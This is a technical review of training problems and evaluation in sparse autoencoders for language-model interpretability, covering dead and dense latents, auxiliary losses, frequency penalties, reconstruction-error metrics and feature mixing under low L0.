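Low L0 also raises the risk of dead latents, because the latents' densities sum to L0 and a smaller sum leaves fewer firings to share. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 9,216 latents on embeddings of medical texts, each a single vector for a whole document or query. On average, 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that dead latents, rather than the Matryoshka design itself, may explain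 why Matryoshka autoencoders did worse at low L0 on its artificial data.

### Resampling

The first widely used remedy was to give dead latents new weights during training. Bricken and colleagues chose these weights to fit activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 updates, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activations.
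3. Give each activation a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one activation with these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and use it as the new decoder direction.
5. Use the same vector for the encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running statistics for all the weights that changed.

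Step 3 squares the loss, so an activation with twice the loss is four times as likely to be drawn. The short encoder row in step 5 makes the new latent fire weakly at first, and mainly on activations like the one it came from, so it barely affects the rest of the dictionary. An activation is usually a mixture of several features, so the new direction is only a starting point.

Resampling gave better results than leaving dead latents alone, but many latents can still die in large dictionaries. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one, and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million alive in the largest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in tests without any remedy, which substantially increased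 reconstruction error. They reduced this to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million latents by combining two methods other than resampling.

### Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder

The first of these is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. To see why this helps, consider a single latent that fires with value f on an activation x (after subtracting b). It changes the squared error by

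f² − 2f(d · x)

If the encoder row is a copy of d, then f = d · x and the change is −(d · x)², so firing always reduces the error. If the encoder row is a random vector unrelated to d, then d · x is about as likely to be negative as positive when the latent fires. The second term then averages to roughly zero, and firing increases the error by about f². Training then makes the latent fire less, which can kill it before its two vectors align.

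If the encoder starts as a full-size copy of the decoder, the combined output can overshoot the input when many latents fire at once. Naihin and Stambler therefore start the encoder of their standard autoencoder at a tenth of the decoder's values.

### The auxiliary loss

The second method gives dead latents a gradient of their own by training them to reconstruct whatever the live latents miss. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a recent version:

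1. Treat a latent as dead if it has not fired on any of the last 10 million activations.
2. For each activation, compute the error r left by the ordinary reconstruction.
3. Take the 256 dead latents with the highest scores, and set any negative scores to zero.
4. Decode these values with the usual decoder directions to get an estimate r̂ of the error.
5. Add ‖r − r̂‖² to the loss, multiplied by 1/32.

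In step 5, implementations can treat r as a fixed target, as *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* does, so that the extra term does not change the main reconstruction. The auxiliary loss can raise the score of a dead latent whose direction matches part of the missing activation. Once the score is high enough, the latent joins the ordinary reconstruction and the auxiliary loss no longer applies to it. In the November 2026 experiments with these settings, at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method to dictionaries that span several layers, where dead latents from all the layers compete for the same places.

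The size of the improvement varies:

| Activations | Dead without the auxiliary loss | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 83% | 0% |
| Medical texts, k = 64 | 2,713 of 9,216 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Medical texts, k = 128 | 1,296 of 9,216 (14%) | 184 (2%) |
| ESM3, layer 24 | about 75% | about 25% |

The Qwen figures, which come from Naihin and Stambler's standard autoencoder, don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss, because the run with the loss also had four times as many latents and ten times as much data. Without the loss, 61% of latents were dead at layer 9 of Qwen and 78% at layer 27. On Gemma 2 2B, between 54% and 69% were dead. Their recipe already included a transposed encoder and a bias that started at the geometric median, so those two steps were not enough to prevent dead latents in these short runs. The cosine encoder left almost no dead latents on Gemma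 even without the auxiliary loss, but at layer 18 of Qwen the best version still left 72% dead.

The medical figures are averages of three runs by Bouchacourt and Brison, who count a latent as dead if it fires on none of the training documents or queries. The runs differed so much that the 95% interval around the average of 38 is plus or minus 116.

### Why the auxiliary loss can fail

Step 3 sets negative scores to zero, so a dead latent with a negative score gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. This explains the poor result on ESM3, where the average activation makes many scores negative from the start.

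Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss mostly prevents further deaths. As the live latents' scores fall early in training, some drop below zero and those latents die. The auxiliary loss gives latents that are still positive but outside the top k a gradient that helps keep them positive. Permanently negative latents need the model to learn b, which the loss does not noticeably speed up. The loss therefore made a large difference when γ was between 10 and 20, but a smaller one at 30 or more, where most dead latents had been negative from the beginning.

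Yao and colleagues looked for a way to get a gradient to latents with negative scores. Using the raw negative scores in step 4 made the auxiliary reconstruction 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match, so the auxiliary term dominated training. Softplus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, outputs about 0.69 for a score of zero, and these small contributions added up across latents. They settled on multiplying negative scores by 0.01, which keeps the contributions small but lets a gradient through. In a synthetic check, this rule gave some gradient to latents with negative scores, which got none under the ReLU. The check did not measure how many latents the change revives in a real model.

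The auxiliary loss also misses latents that fire just often enough not to count as dead, because each firing restarts the count in step 1.

### Whether revived latents are useful

More live latents can make a dictionary better. Simon and colleagues tested ESM3 dictionaries on 187 known biological concepts, counting a concept as identified if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. A dictionary of 8,192 latents identified 73 concepts when b started at zero and 127 when b started at the centre of the activations. Even with only 2,048 latents, a centred dictionary identified 100. On synthetic data, centring raised the average cosine similarity between true features and learned directions from 0.38 to 0.97. But centring prevents latents from dying and also changes how all the others train, so we can infer little from these gains about latents that die and later revive.

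A dictionary with fewer dead latents can still be worse. In the same paper, normalising each ESM3 activation separately, instead of subtracting the average, reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary identified fewer biological concepts.

Bouchacourt and Brison tested revival more directly by using their latents to search for medical documents. The auxiliary loss revived nearly all the dead latents but did not improve search quality. Quality was about the same on the collection used for training and in seven of ten comparisons on other collections. It was lower in the other three, with the largest drop from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100. A latent can reduce the remaining reconstruction error without representing anything that helps match a question to its answer.

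Naihin and Stambler's main experiment provides further evidence that live latents are not necessarily useful. With the auxiliary loss on, their standard autoencoder had 64,450 live latents, but only 8,661 had a counterpart in the cosine autoencoder with a similar direction and similar firing. For the other 55,789, 86% of firings were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Adding these latents to the matched ones barely improved the detection of labelled concepts such as a text's language. They may still represent something those labels do not cover, since a language model rated about a fifth of latents in each autoencoder as interpretable.

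## Are latents that fire very often errors or real features?

Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes on more than half. Often, the passages that activate them have nothing obvious in common. One view is that dense latents are by-products of training and that researchers should penalise them or filter them out. The other is that language models represent some information on nearly every token, so an autoencoder needs latents that fire that often to reconstruct the activations.

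### The case for removing dense latents

The first position draws on the JumpReLU experiments with Gemma 2 9B, where JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more dense latents than Gated ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured densities on about ten million tokens. Even in the worst case, fewer than 0.06% of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary were dense, or at most 78. But if 78 latents each fired on 30% of tokens, they would account for about 23 of the active latents on an average token, and these autoencoders had an L0 below 100.

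Dense latents also tended to be harder to interpret, although less so in sparser autoencoders. The paper lists them as a limitation of JumpReLU and suggests that a different loss could reduce their number. However, a footnote cautions that JumpReLU's better reconstruction might depend on its dense latents, in which case removing them would worsen reconstruction towards the level of the Gated design.

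The L0 penalty may be one cause of dense latents. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the method's developers guessed that an L1 penalty would get rid of them, but had not checked. The guess is plausible because the L0 penalty for each firing, unlike the L1 penalty, does not increase with the firing's strength, even for a latent that fires strongly on half of all tokens. The developer did know that switching to L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

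### A penalty on frequency

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained why an L0 penalty does so little to prevent dense latents. Because the densities sum to L0, the penalty is the same whether one latent fires often or many fire rarely. The team added a term that grows with the square of each density:

penalty = λ × [(p₁ + p₁²/p₀) + (p₂ + p₂²/p₀) + …]

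The researchers choose p₀, the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With p₀ = 10%, three ways of producing the same number of firings compare as follows:

| Latents | Ordinary penalty (÷ λ) | With the squared term (÷ λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent firing on 40% of tokens | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 latents firing on 10% each | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40 latents firing on 1% each | 0.4 | 0.44 |

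As in ordinary JumpReLU training, the penalty acts only on the thresholds, but each firing now adds λ(1 + 2p/p₀) to the penalty instead of the same λ for every latent. This is 9λ for the latent that fires on 40% of tokens and 1.02λ for one that fires on 0.1%.

The team also considered using the squared term alone. At a fixed L0, that would minimise the variance of the densities, which would remove the rare latents along with the dense ones.

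In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the combined penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the density histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders. So the problem raised in the footnote did not occur, at least at this one layer.

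The effect on interpretability depended on how the team averaged the scores. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, and 20 that fire on 30% of tokens and score 0.2. The plain average is 0.80. Weighting by frequency lowers it to 0.58, because the 20 dense latents produce 6 of every 16 firings. The weighted average is closer to what someone sees when looking at the latents active on a piece of text. The team found no clear pattern across designs in the plain averages. When they weighted by frequency, the new penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. Under the new penalty, scores also rose with L0 beyond a certain point, which the team could not explain.

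Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. The penalty may just break one dense latent into many rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. It encourages this because 40 latents that each cover an arbitrary fortieth of the original's firings can give the same reconstruction with less than a quarter of the penalty (last row of the table). The team noted that the Gated design might be doing this too.

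A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty. The reader argued that if the model has a subspace that is active on most tokens, splitting it up could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features. The reply was that the penalty was a proof of concept and that improvised training methods often work well as long as the evaluation measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do.

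McDougall and colleagues nevertheless included a frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2. When they set the penalty high, no latents with an activation density above 10% remained. They don't report how this affected reconstruction error. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations themselves:

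1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.
2. They took the decoder directions of all its dense latents and found the subspace these span, meaning every vector that a mixture of them can produce.
3. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense and trained a third autoencoder.

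The autoencoder from step 3 learned almost no dense latents, while the one from step 4 still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 latents and with 32,768. Unlike many ultralow-density latents, dense latents did not disappear with longer training. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 updates.

This is good evidence that dense latents are not accidents of optimisation, since accidental ones should have reappeared in step 3. It is weaker evidence about what they represent. Suppose the activations along some direction are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and a latent fires whenever the component along that direction exceeds τ. Its density is then Φ(−τ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% when s = τ, 31% when s = 2τ and 40% when s = 4τ. Any direction with enough variance can therefore support a dense latent, whether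 the variance comes from one feature or from the sum of hundreds of rarer ones, and removing the direction would remove the latent in both cases. The control in step 4 removed as many directions, but presumably much less of the variance.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they describe telling these apart from real dense features as an open problem.

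### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score. With e for encoder rows, d for decoder directions and cos for cosine similarity, the score is

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If a latent's encoder row and decoder direction have cosines of −0.95 and −0.97 with those of another latent, the pair's antipodality score is the product, 0.92. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the team found no such pairs. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The association between density and antipodality also held in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

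The likely cause is that a latent's value cannot be negative. If a signal runs from −2 to 2 along one direction, a single latent can reconstruct only the positive half, so the autoencoder needs a second latent, pointing the other way, for the negative half. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, the two latents in a pair never fire together. Interpreting only one of them therefore misses half of the signal's range.

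*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes latents that can take either sign, so one latent covers both directions along a line. This would free up space in the dictionary, but each remaining latent would fire even more often.

### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what dense latents do, Sun and colleagues examined public dictionaries of 16,000 latents for the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They described six classes, each with an automatic test:

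| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 (in size) with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text at all depths |
| Context-binding | When steering changes which of two topics the model continues with, it does so in the intended direction more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
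| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the ten directions that affect the logits least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Knowing whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
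| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Throughout |

Latent 8680 in layer 5 is a position latent that responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Researchers found such latents by running the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measuring the projection of each activation onto the latent's decoder direction. They used the projection instead of the latent's own value because the direction might carry position information even when the latent is below its threshold. Adding extra line breaks for formatting did not change the latent's behaviour, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than the line-break character. It makes sense for a signal like this to be dense, because a model always needs rough information about position to predict, say, when a sentence will end.

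The evidence for entropy regulation is a pair of nullspace latents in layer 25, numbers 13748 and 14325. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The two latents' directions lie mostly in a subspace that the final matrix, which converts the residual stream to logits, maps to nearly zero. They can still influence the prediction indirectly, because before applying this matrix the model rescales the stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a multiple of its length.

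Suppose the stream has two coordinates and only the first affects the logits. Dividing the vector (3, 0) by its length gives (1, 0). If a nullspace signal adds 4 to the second coordinate, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the part that affects the logits is 40% smaller. If this reduces the gap between the logits of two competing tokens from 5 to 3, the probability of the leading token falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, so the signal lowers the model's confidence without favouring either token.

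The measurements fit this account. The pair's activity correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, and removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. When the team held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, the effect shrank substantially. Yet nullspace latents are hard to interpret from the passages where they fire, and the tokens they promote are mostly ones that were rare in training. A latent can therefore fail the usual interpretability tests and still have a clear function. Some nullspace latents barely changed the entropy, so not all of them serve this function.

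In layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. But across the whole model, the taxonomy accounts for less than half of the dense latents. The tests are also rough, and a latent can pass one without being understood. This is clearest for the last class in the table.

### The first principal component

Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair of dense latents usually covered most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. An autoencoder would naturally use latents for this component, because capturing it reduces reconstruction error more than capturing any other single direction. The other dense latents had little to do with even the top five components, although Sun and colleagues had expected dense latents in general to reconstruct the top few. Changing the dictionary's size or its L0 neither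 removed the pair nor added many more like it.

This pair of dense latents is classified by direction, and the latents were generally not interpretable. There is no strong reason to expect them to be, because a principal component is defined by variance alone. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each with a variance of 4, and their strengths have a covariance of 2. The first principal component points halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each. A latent on that line would reconstruct a lot of the activation without representing either feature.

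### Real signals without a fixed meaning

Context-binding latents pose a different problem because they fire on long runs of tokens about one subject, but the subject changes from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, latent 7541 fired on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference.

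Sun and colleagues tested whether such pairs affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B the beginning of a text, collected the phrases on which each member of a pair had fired, and let the model continue. They then repeated this after removing the pair's contribution and adding one of its two directions at twice its earlier strength. A second language model judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled. For several pairs, more than three quarters of the changes went the intended way, including 81.5% for one pair in layer 13.

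The judge could usually decide only when given phrases from the same text. For latents 7541 and 2009, it labeled 4% of cases unclear with phrases from the same text and 71% with phrases from other texts. Across the 11 best pairs, these rates were 2–5% and 53–80%, respectively.

These directions may work like a variable, marking whichever of two topics is current, or they may represent a general property too abstract for anyone to have named. The team favours the first reading but can't rule out the second. On either reading, the direction affects the model's behaviour but isn't monosemantic in the ordinary sense, because no single description of its subject holds across texts. "The current topic" might accurately describe the latent's role, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which words make the latent fire without reading the text first.

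Latents that fire almost constantly are even harder to describe. In the chest X-ray dictionary of Bouzid and colleagues, latent 7633 fired on 99.3% of 500,000 sampled tokens, and its description had an F1 score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Another latent fired on 86.8% of tokens, and its description, about detailed comparison with earlier images, scored 0.67. By contrast, a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle below the lungs) fired on 159 tokens, and its description scored 0.97.

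Density alone can't be blamed for this. Across the whole dictionary, density and F1 were not correlated, and the team had accidentally reversed the sizes of the Matryoshka groups, which seems to have slightly reduced interpretability. The test is also poorly suited to dense latents. A latent that fires on 99.3% of tokens conveys only about 0.06 bits by firing or not firing, so whatever it represents is probably in how strongly it fires, which a description of when it is active would miss. Such a latent may also carry no more information than a constant. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions closely matched the decoder bias, which the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction anyway.

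### Why sparsity gives little guidance

A sparse autoencoder finds the right directions because the wrong ones need more active latents. For example, if two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only the first is present, the correct dictionary needs one active latent, while a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two. If the features are rarely present together, this difference pushes training towards the correct directions.

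If both features are present on every token, the advantage disappears. The correct dictionary represents an activation of (2, 1) with two latents, at values of 2 and 1. The rotated dictionary also uses two, at 2.12 and 0.71. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly at the same L0, so an L0 penalty does not favor either.

This may be why latents for sentence position and paragraph position are hard to tell apart in the Gemma dictionaries. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, and Sun and colleagues suggest some of these latents mix the two signals. The same explanation would also account for the finding in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that autoencoders trained from different random starts agreed on the subspace of the dense latents but not on the individual latents within it. The subspace is therefore more likely to be part of the model than any single dense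 latent is.

Dense latents mostly reflect something in the activations, so it is wrong to treat them as training noise. But "features" is too strong a word for many of them if it means that the model itself uses each latent's direction. Sun and colleagues call for methods that give dense subspaces their own capacity, which seems better than keeping the latents as they are or penalising them until they break up.

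### What a density cut-off discards

Removing every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens would eliminate only about 100 of the 16,384 latents in the layer 25 dictionary. These would include the pair that regulates entropy and latent 15287, which affects the chances of tokens beginning with R and fires on 16% of tokens. The cut-off would keep latent 357, which does the same for tokens beginning with "br", because it fires on 0.6%. Latents 15287 and 357 belong to the same family and differ mainly in how common their letters are.

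The cut-off is also arbitrary for latents near it. In the first few layers, the number of latents with densities just above 5% or 10% jumps from one layer to the next, mostly because of latents related to parts of speech. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps, which don't occur at 20%, to variation in training. Whether a cut-off removes one of these latents may therefore depend as much on the training run as on the model.

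Filtering out frequent latents after training omits the information they carry from the analysis, while a frequency penalty during training pushes it into rarer latents or into the reconstruction error. The model still uses that information in both cases. The loss is small for someone searching a dictionary for rare, nameable topics, and Smith and colleagues give good reason to think that the remaining latents will be easier to interpret. The loss is more serious for someone studying why a model's confidence in an answer was low, or how it predicted the end of a sentence. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a set of public dictionaries built for this second use, with very small inner groups that make the model's most frequent features easier to study.

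## What does reconstruction error measure, and can it rank dictionaries?

Researchers normally compute reconstruction error for a whole dictionary, whereas density describes a single latent. They use the error to choose between designs, dictionary sizes and training settings.

### Error as a share of the variance

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. The raw number means little, because doubling the length of every activation quadruples it. Researchers therefore divide it by the variance of the activations, which is the error they would get by always predicting the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

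FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x‖² − ‖mean of x‖²)

Explained variance is 1 − FVU. Gao and colleagues call the FVU "normalized MSE".

Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100, and the mean activation has a squared length of 80. The variance is then 20, so an average squared error of 5 gives an FVU of 25% and an explained variance of 75%. Dividing the error by 100 would give only 5%, but this would credit the dictionary with reproducing the mean activation, which the decoder bias can do without any latents.

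FVU depends mostly on the directions that vary most, and very little on rare features. If a feature has a strength of 10 and occurs on one token in 10,000, missing it completely adds about 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error, which is 0.05% of the variance in the example.

A low error is also easy to achieve if many latents can fire. For activations with n coordinates, a dictionary of 2n latents, one for each direction along each coordinate, reconstructs every activation perfectly. But these latents are just the original coordinates split by sign, so they explain nothing about the activations. Researchers therefore report the error together with L0.

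### Loss recovered

A small error can do a lot of damage if it affects something the model relies on, and a large one can be harmless. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. They often compare this with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

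The dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into these percentages. They expected a long tail of features, so each further gain would require more latents than the last.

The comparison with zeros can also make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. The score is 80% if zeros raise the loss to 4.0, but 98% if they raise it to 13.0, even though the reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss in both cases.

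Bricken's team zeroed one MLP layer, which leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss far more, so almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. When Gao's team inserted reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider the compute comparison the more natural measure.

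Dictionaries with lower MSE often raise next-token loss less. When Gao's team held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, the increase in loss followed a power law in the MSE. The relationship is looser between designs, since TopK autoencoders raised the loss less than the other designs at the same MSE.

### The plot of L0 against error

To compare designs, researchers train each one at several levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. This gives a curve for each design, and the design with the lower curve is considered better. Most claims that one design beats another are based on plots like this.

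Ranking dictionaries by reconstruction error assumes that good reconstruction from few latents is hard to achieve by accident. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the argument that when only a few latents can fire, any misalignment between their directions and the true features should badly damage the reconstruction.

The errors on these plots are quite predictable. For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, trained to the lowest error that a given amount of compute allows, Gao and colleagues fitted

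FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴

where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. For autoencoders with n latents trained until the error stopped improving, they found

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not depend on n, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

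| Active latents (k) | FVU with 16,384 latents | FVU with 131,072 latents | FVU with unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Gao's team did not expect some error to remain however many latents they added. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. The formula holds only for small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at the same k.

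Gao and colleagues warn against comparing reconstruction error between dictionaries of different sizes. Choosing 32 latents out of a million conveys more information than choosing 32 out of a thousand, so reconstruction is easier with the larger dictionary. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation and only one active at a time (k = 1) would reconstruct perfectly but reveal no structure.

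*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders reach most of their reconstruction quality within 5 million tokens, but need far more before retraining produces the same latents.

### Description length as a single score

Bricken's team tried to replace the plot's two numbers for each dictionary with one, total information, which is the amount of information needed to describe both the autoencoder and the data. They hoped the best dictionary would have the lowest total, but the total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could have a lower total than sparser runs with a higher error, so the team gave up on the idea.

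Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, revived the approach with one important change: they compare only dictionaries that have the same reconstruction error. A dense dictionary then gets no credit for a lower error. If each active latent's value takes B bits, the cost of describing one activation is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where m is the number of latents and log₂ m is the cost of saying which latent is active. Lowering L0 saves bits, but keeping the error constant then usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each active latent more expensive to name.

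With B = 7, a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activation values takes 5,376. A dictionary at the other extreme has a latent for every possible 128-token text, with only one active at a time. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but that figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ m instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006. The GPT-2 autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, although its reconstruction is imperfect and the other two are exact.

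Description length can also penalise unnecessary splitting, which L0 rewards. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstructions are identical. Adding up the entropy of each latent's on-off pattern gives:

| Tokens with both properties | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
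|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Adding a third latent for the combination of A and B lowers L0 in both rows, but it reduces description length only in the second, where A and B usually occur together.

On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes. The result is encouraging but small. For GPT-2, they only calculated the description length of an existing autoencoder. The method also cannot determine the best L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because changing L0 alone changes the error.

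### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

The most serious objection to ranking dictionaries by error comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated activations from 50 known, orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 11 features were present at a time, and some tended to occur together or apart. The researchers then trained a BatchTopK autoencoder that could use an average of only five latents per input.

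An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, even though every one of its latents mixed several features. An autoencoder built with the 50 correct directions and held to the same L0 had a higher error of 4.88. An autoencoder trained with the true L0 of 11 learned the correct features.

A smaller experiment shows what the mixing looks like. It uses five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, training finds all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquire some of feature 0's direction, but none of one another's. If feature 0 is instead negatively correlated with the others, their latents acquire a negative amount of its direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the training with an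 L0 of 1.8 from the correct dictionary, so training moved the autoencoder away from the right answer.

To see why, take two features at right angles, both with strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The dictionary has two latents, but only one can fire at a time. The second latent stays at (0, 1), and the table compares two directions for the first:

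| First latent | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), correct | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55), mixed | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When both features are present, the correct latent leaves out the second one. The mixed latent represents both imperfectly, which gives a lower squared error. The error falls to zero if the dictionary keeps the first latent at (1, 0) and moves the second to (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of the two features.

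### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two results about this effect. The first is that with two features and one active latent, as in the example, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features if they ever occur together.

The second covers any number of features. Suppose that on some inputs one latent fires while the latent for another feature that is present does not. This must happen whenever an input contains more features than the number of latents allowed to fire. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small change to the dictionary lowers the error.

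The proof tilts the first latent slightly towards the excluded feature. With both strengths at 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on inputs where the second latent falls below the cutoff, and rises from 0 to at most 0.02 on other inputs. The decrease is proportional to the tilt, while the increase is proportional to its square. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, however rare the inputs where the error falls.

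The theorem does not fully match the experiments. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, and it predicts that latents will acquire a positive amount of the excluded feature. In the five-feature experiment, however, latents did not mix features when the correlation was zero, and they mixed them negatively when it was negative. The paper attributes the negative mixing to the same derivation, but the key quantity in that derivation is the product of two positive strengths, which cannot be negative.

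The decoder bias is a likely explanation, because the theorem assumes there isn't one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had earlier tested an autoencoder with one latent and two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly, and the bias took on the average amount of the second. Once the bias supplies that average, a latent can reduce the error further only by predicting when the second feature is more or less common than usual. It can do this only if the features are correlated, and it may need a negative component of the second feature.

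### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* describes the same kind of mixing when a dictionary has too few latents, rather than too few active latents. In one experiment, the autoencoder had one latent for two features. The second feature occurred 20% of the time when the first was present, and never without it. The latent pointed mainly along the first feature but included about a quarter as much of the second. Increasing the L1 penalty could not prevent this, because including the second feature did not make the latent fire more often.

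Hedging can look like absorption, but it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the pressure for sparsity, and it gets worse in narrow dictionaries rather than wide ones. The inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder are in effect narrow dictionaries, so these autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

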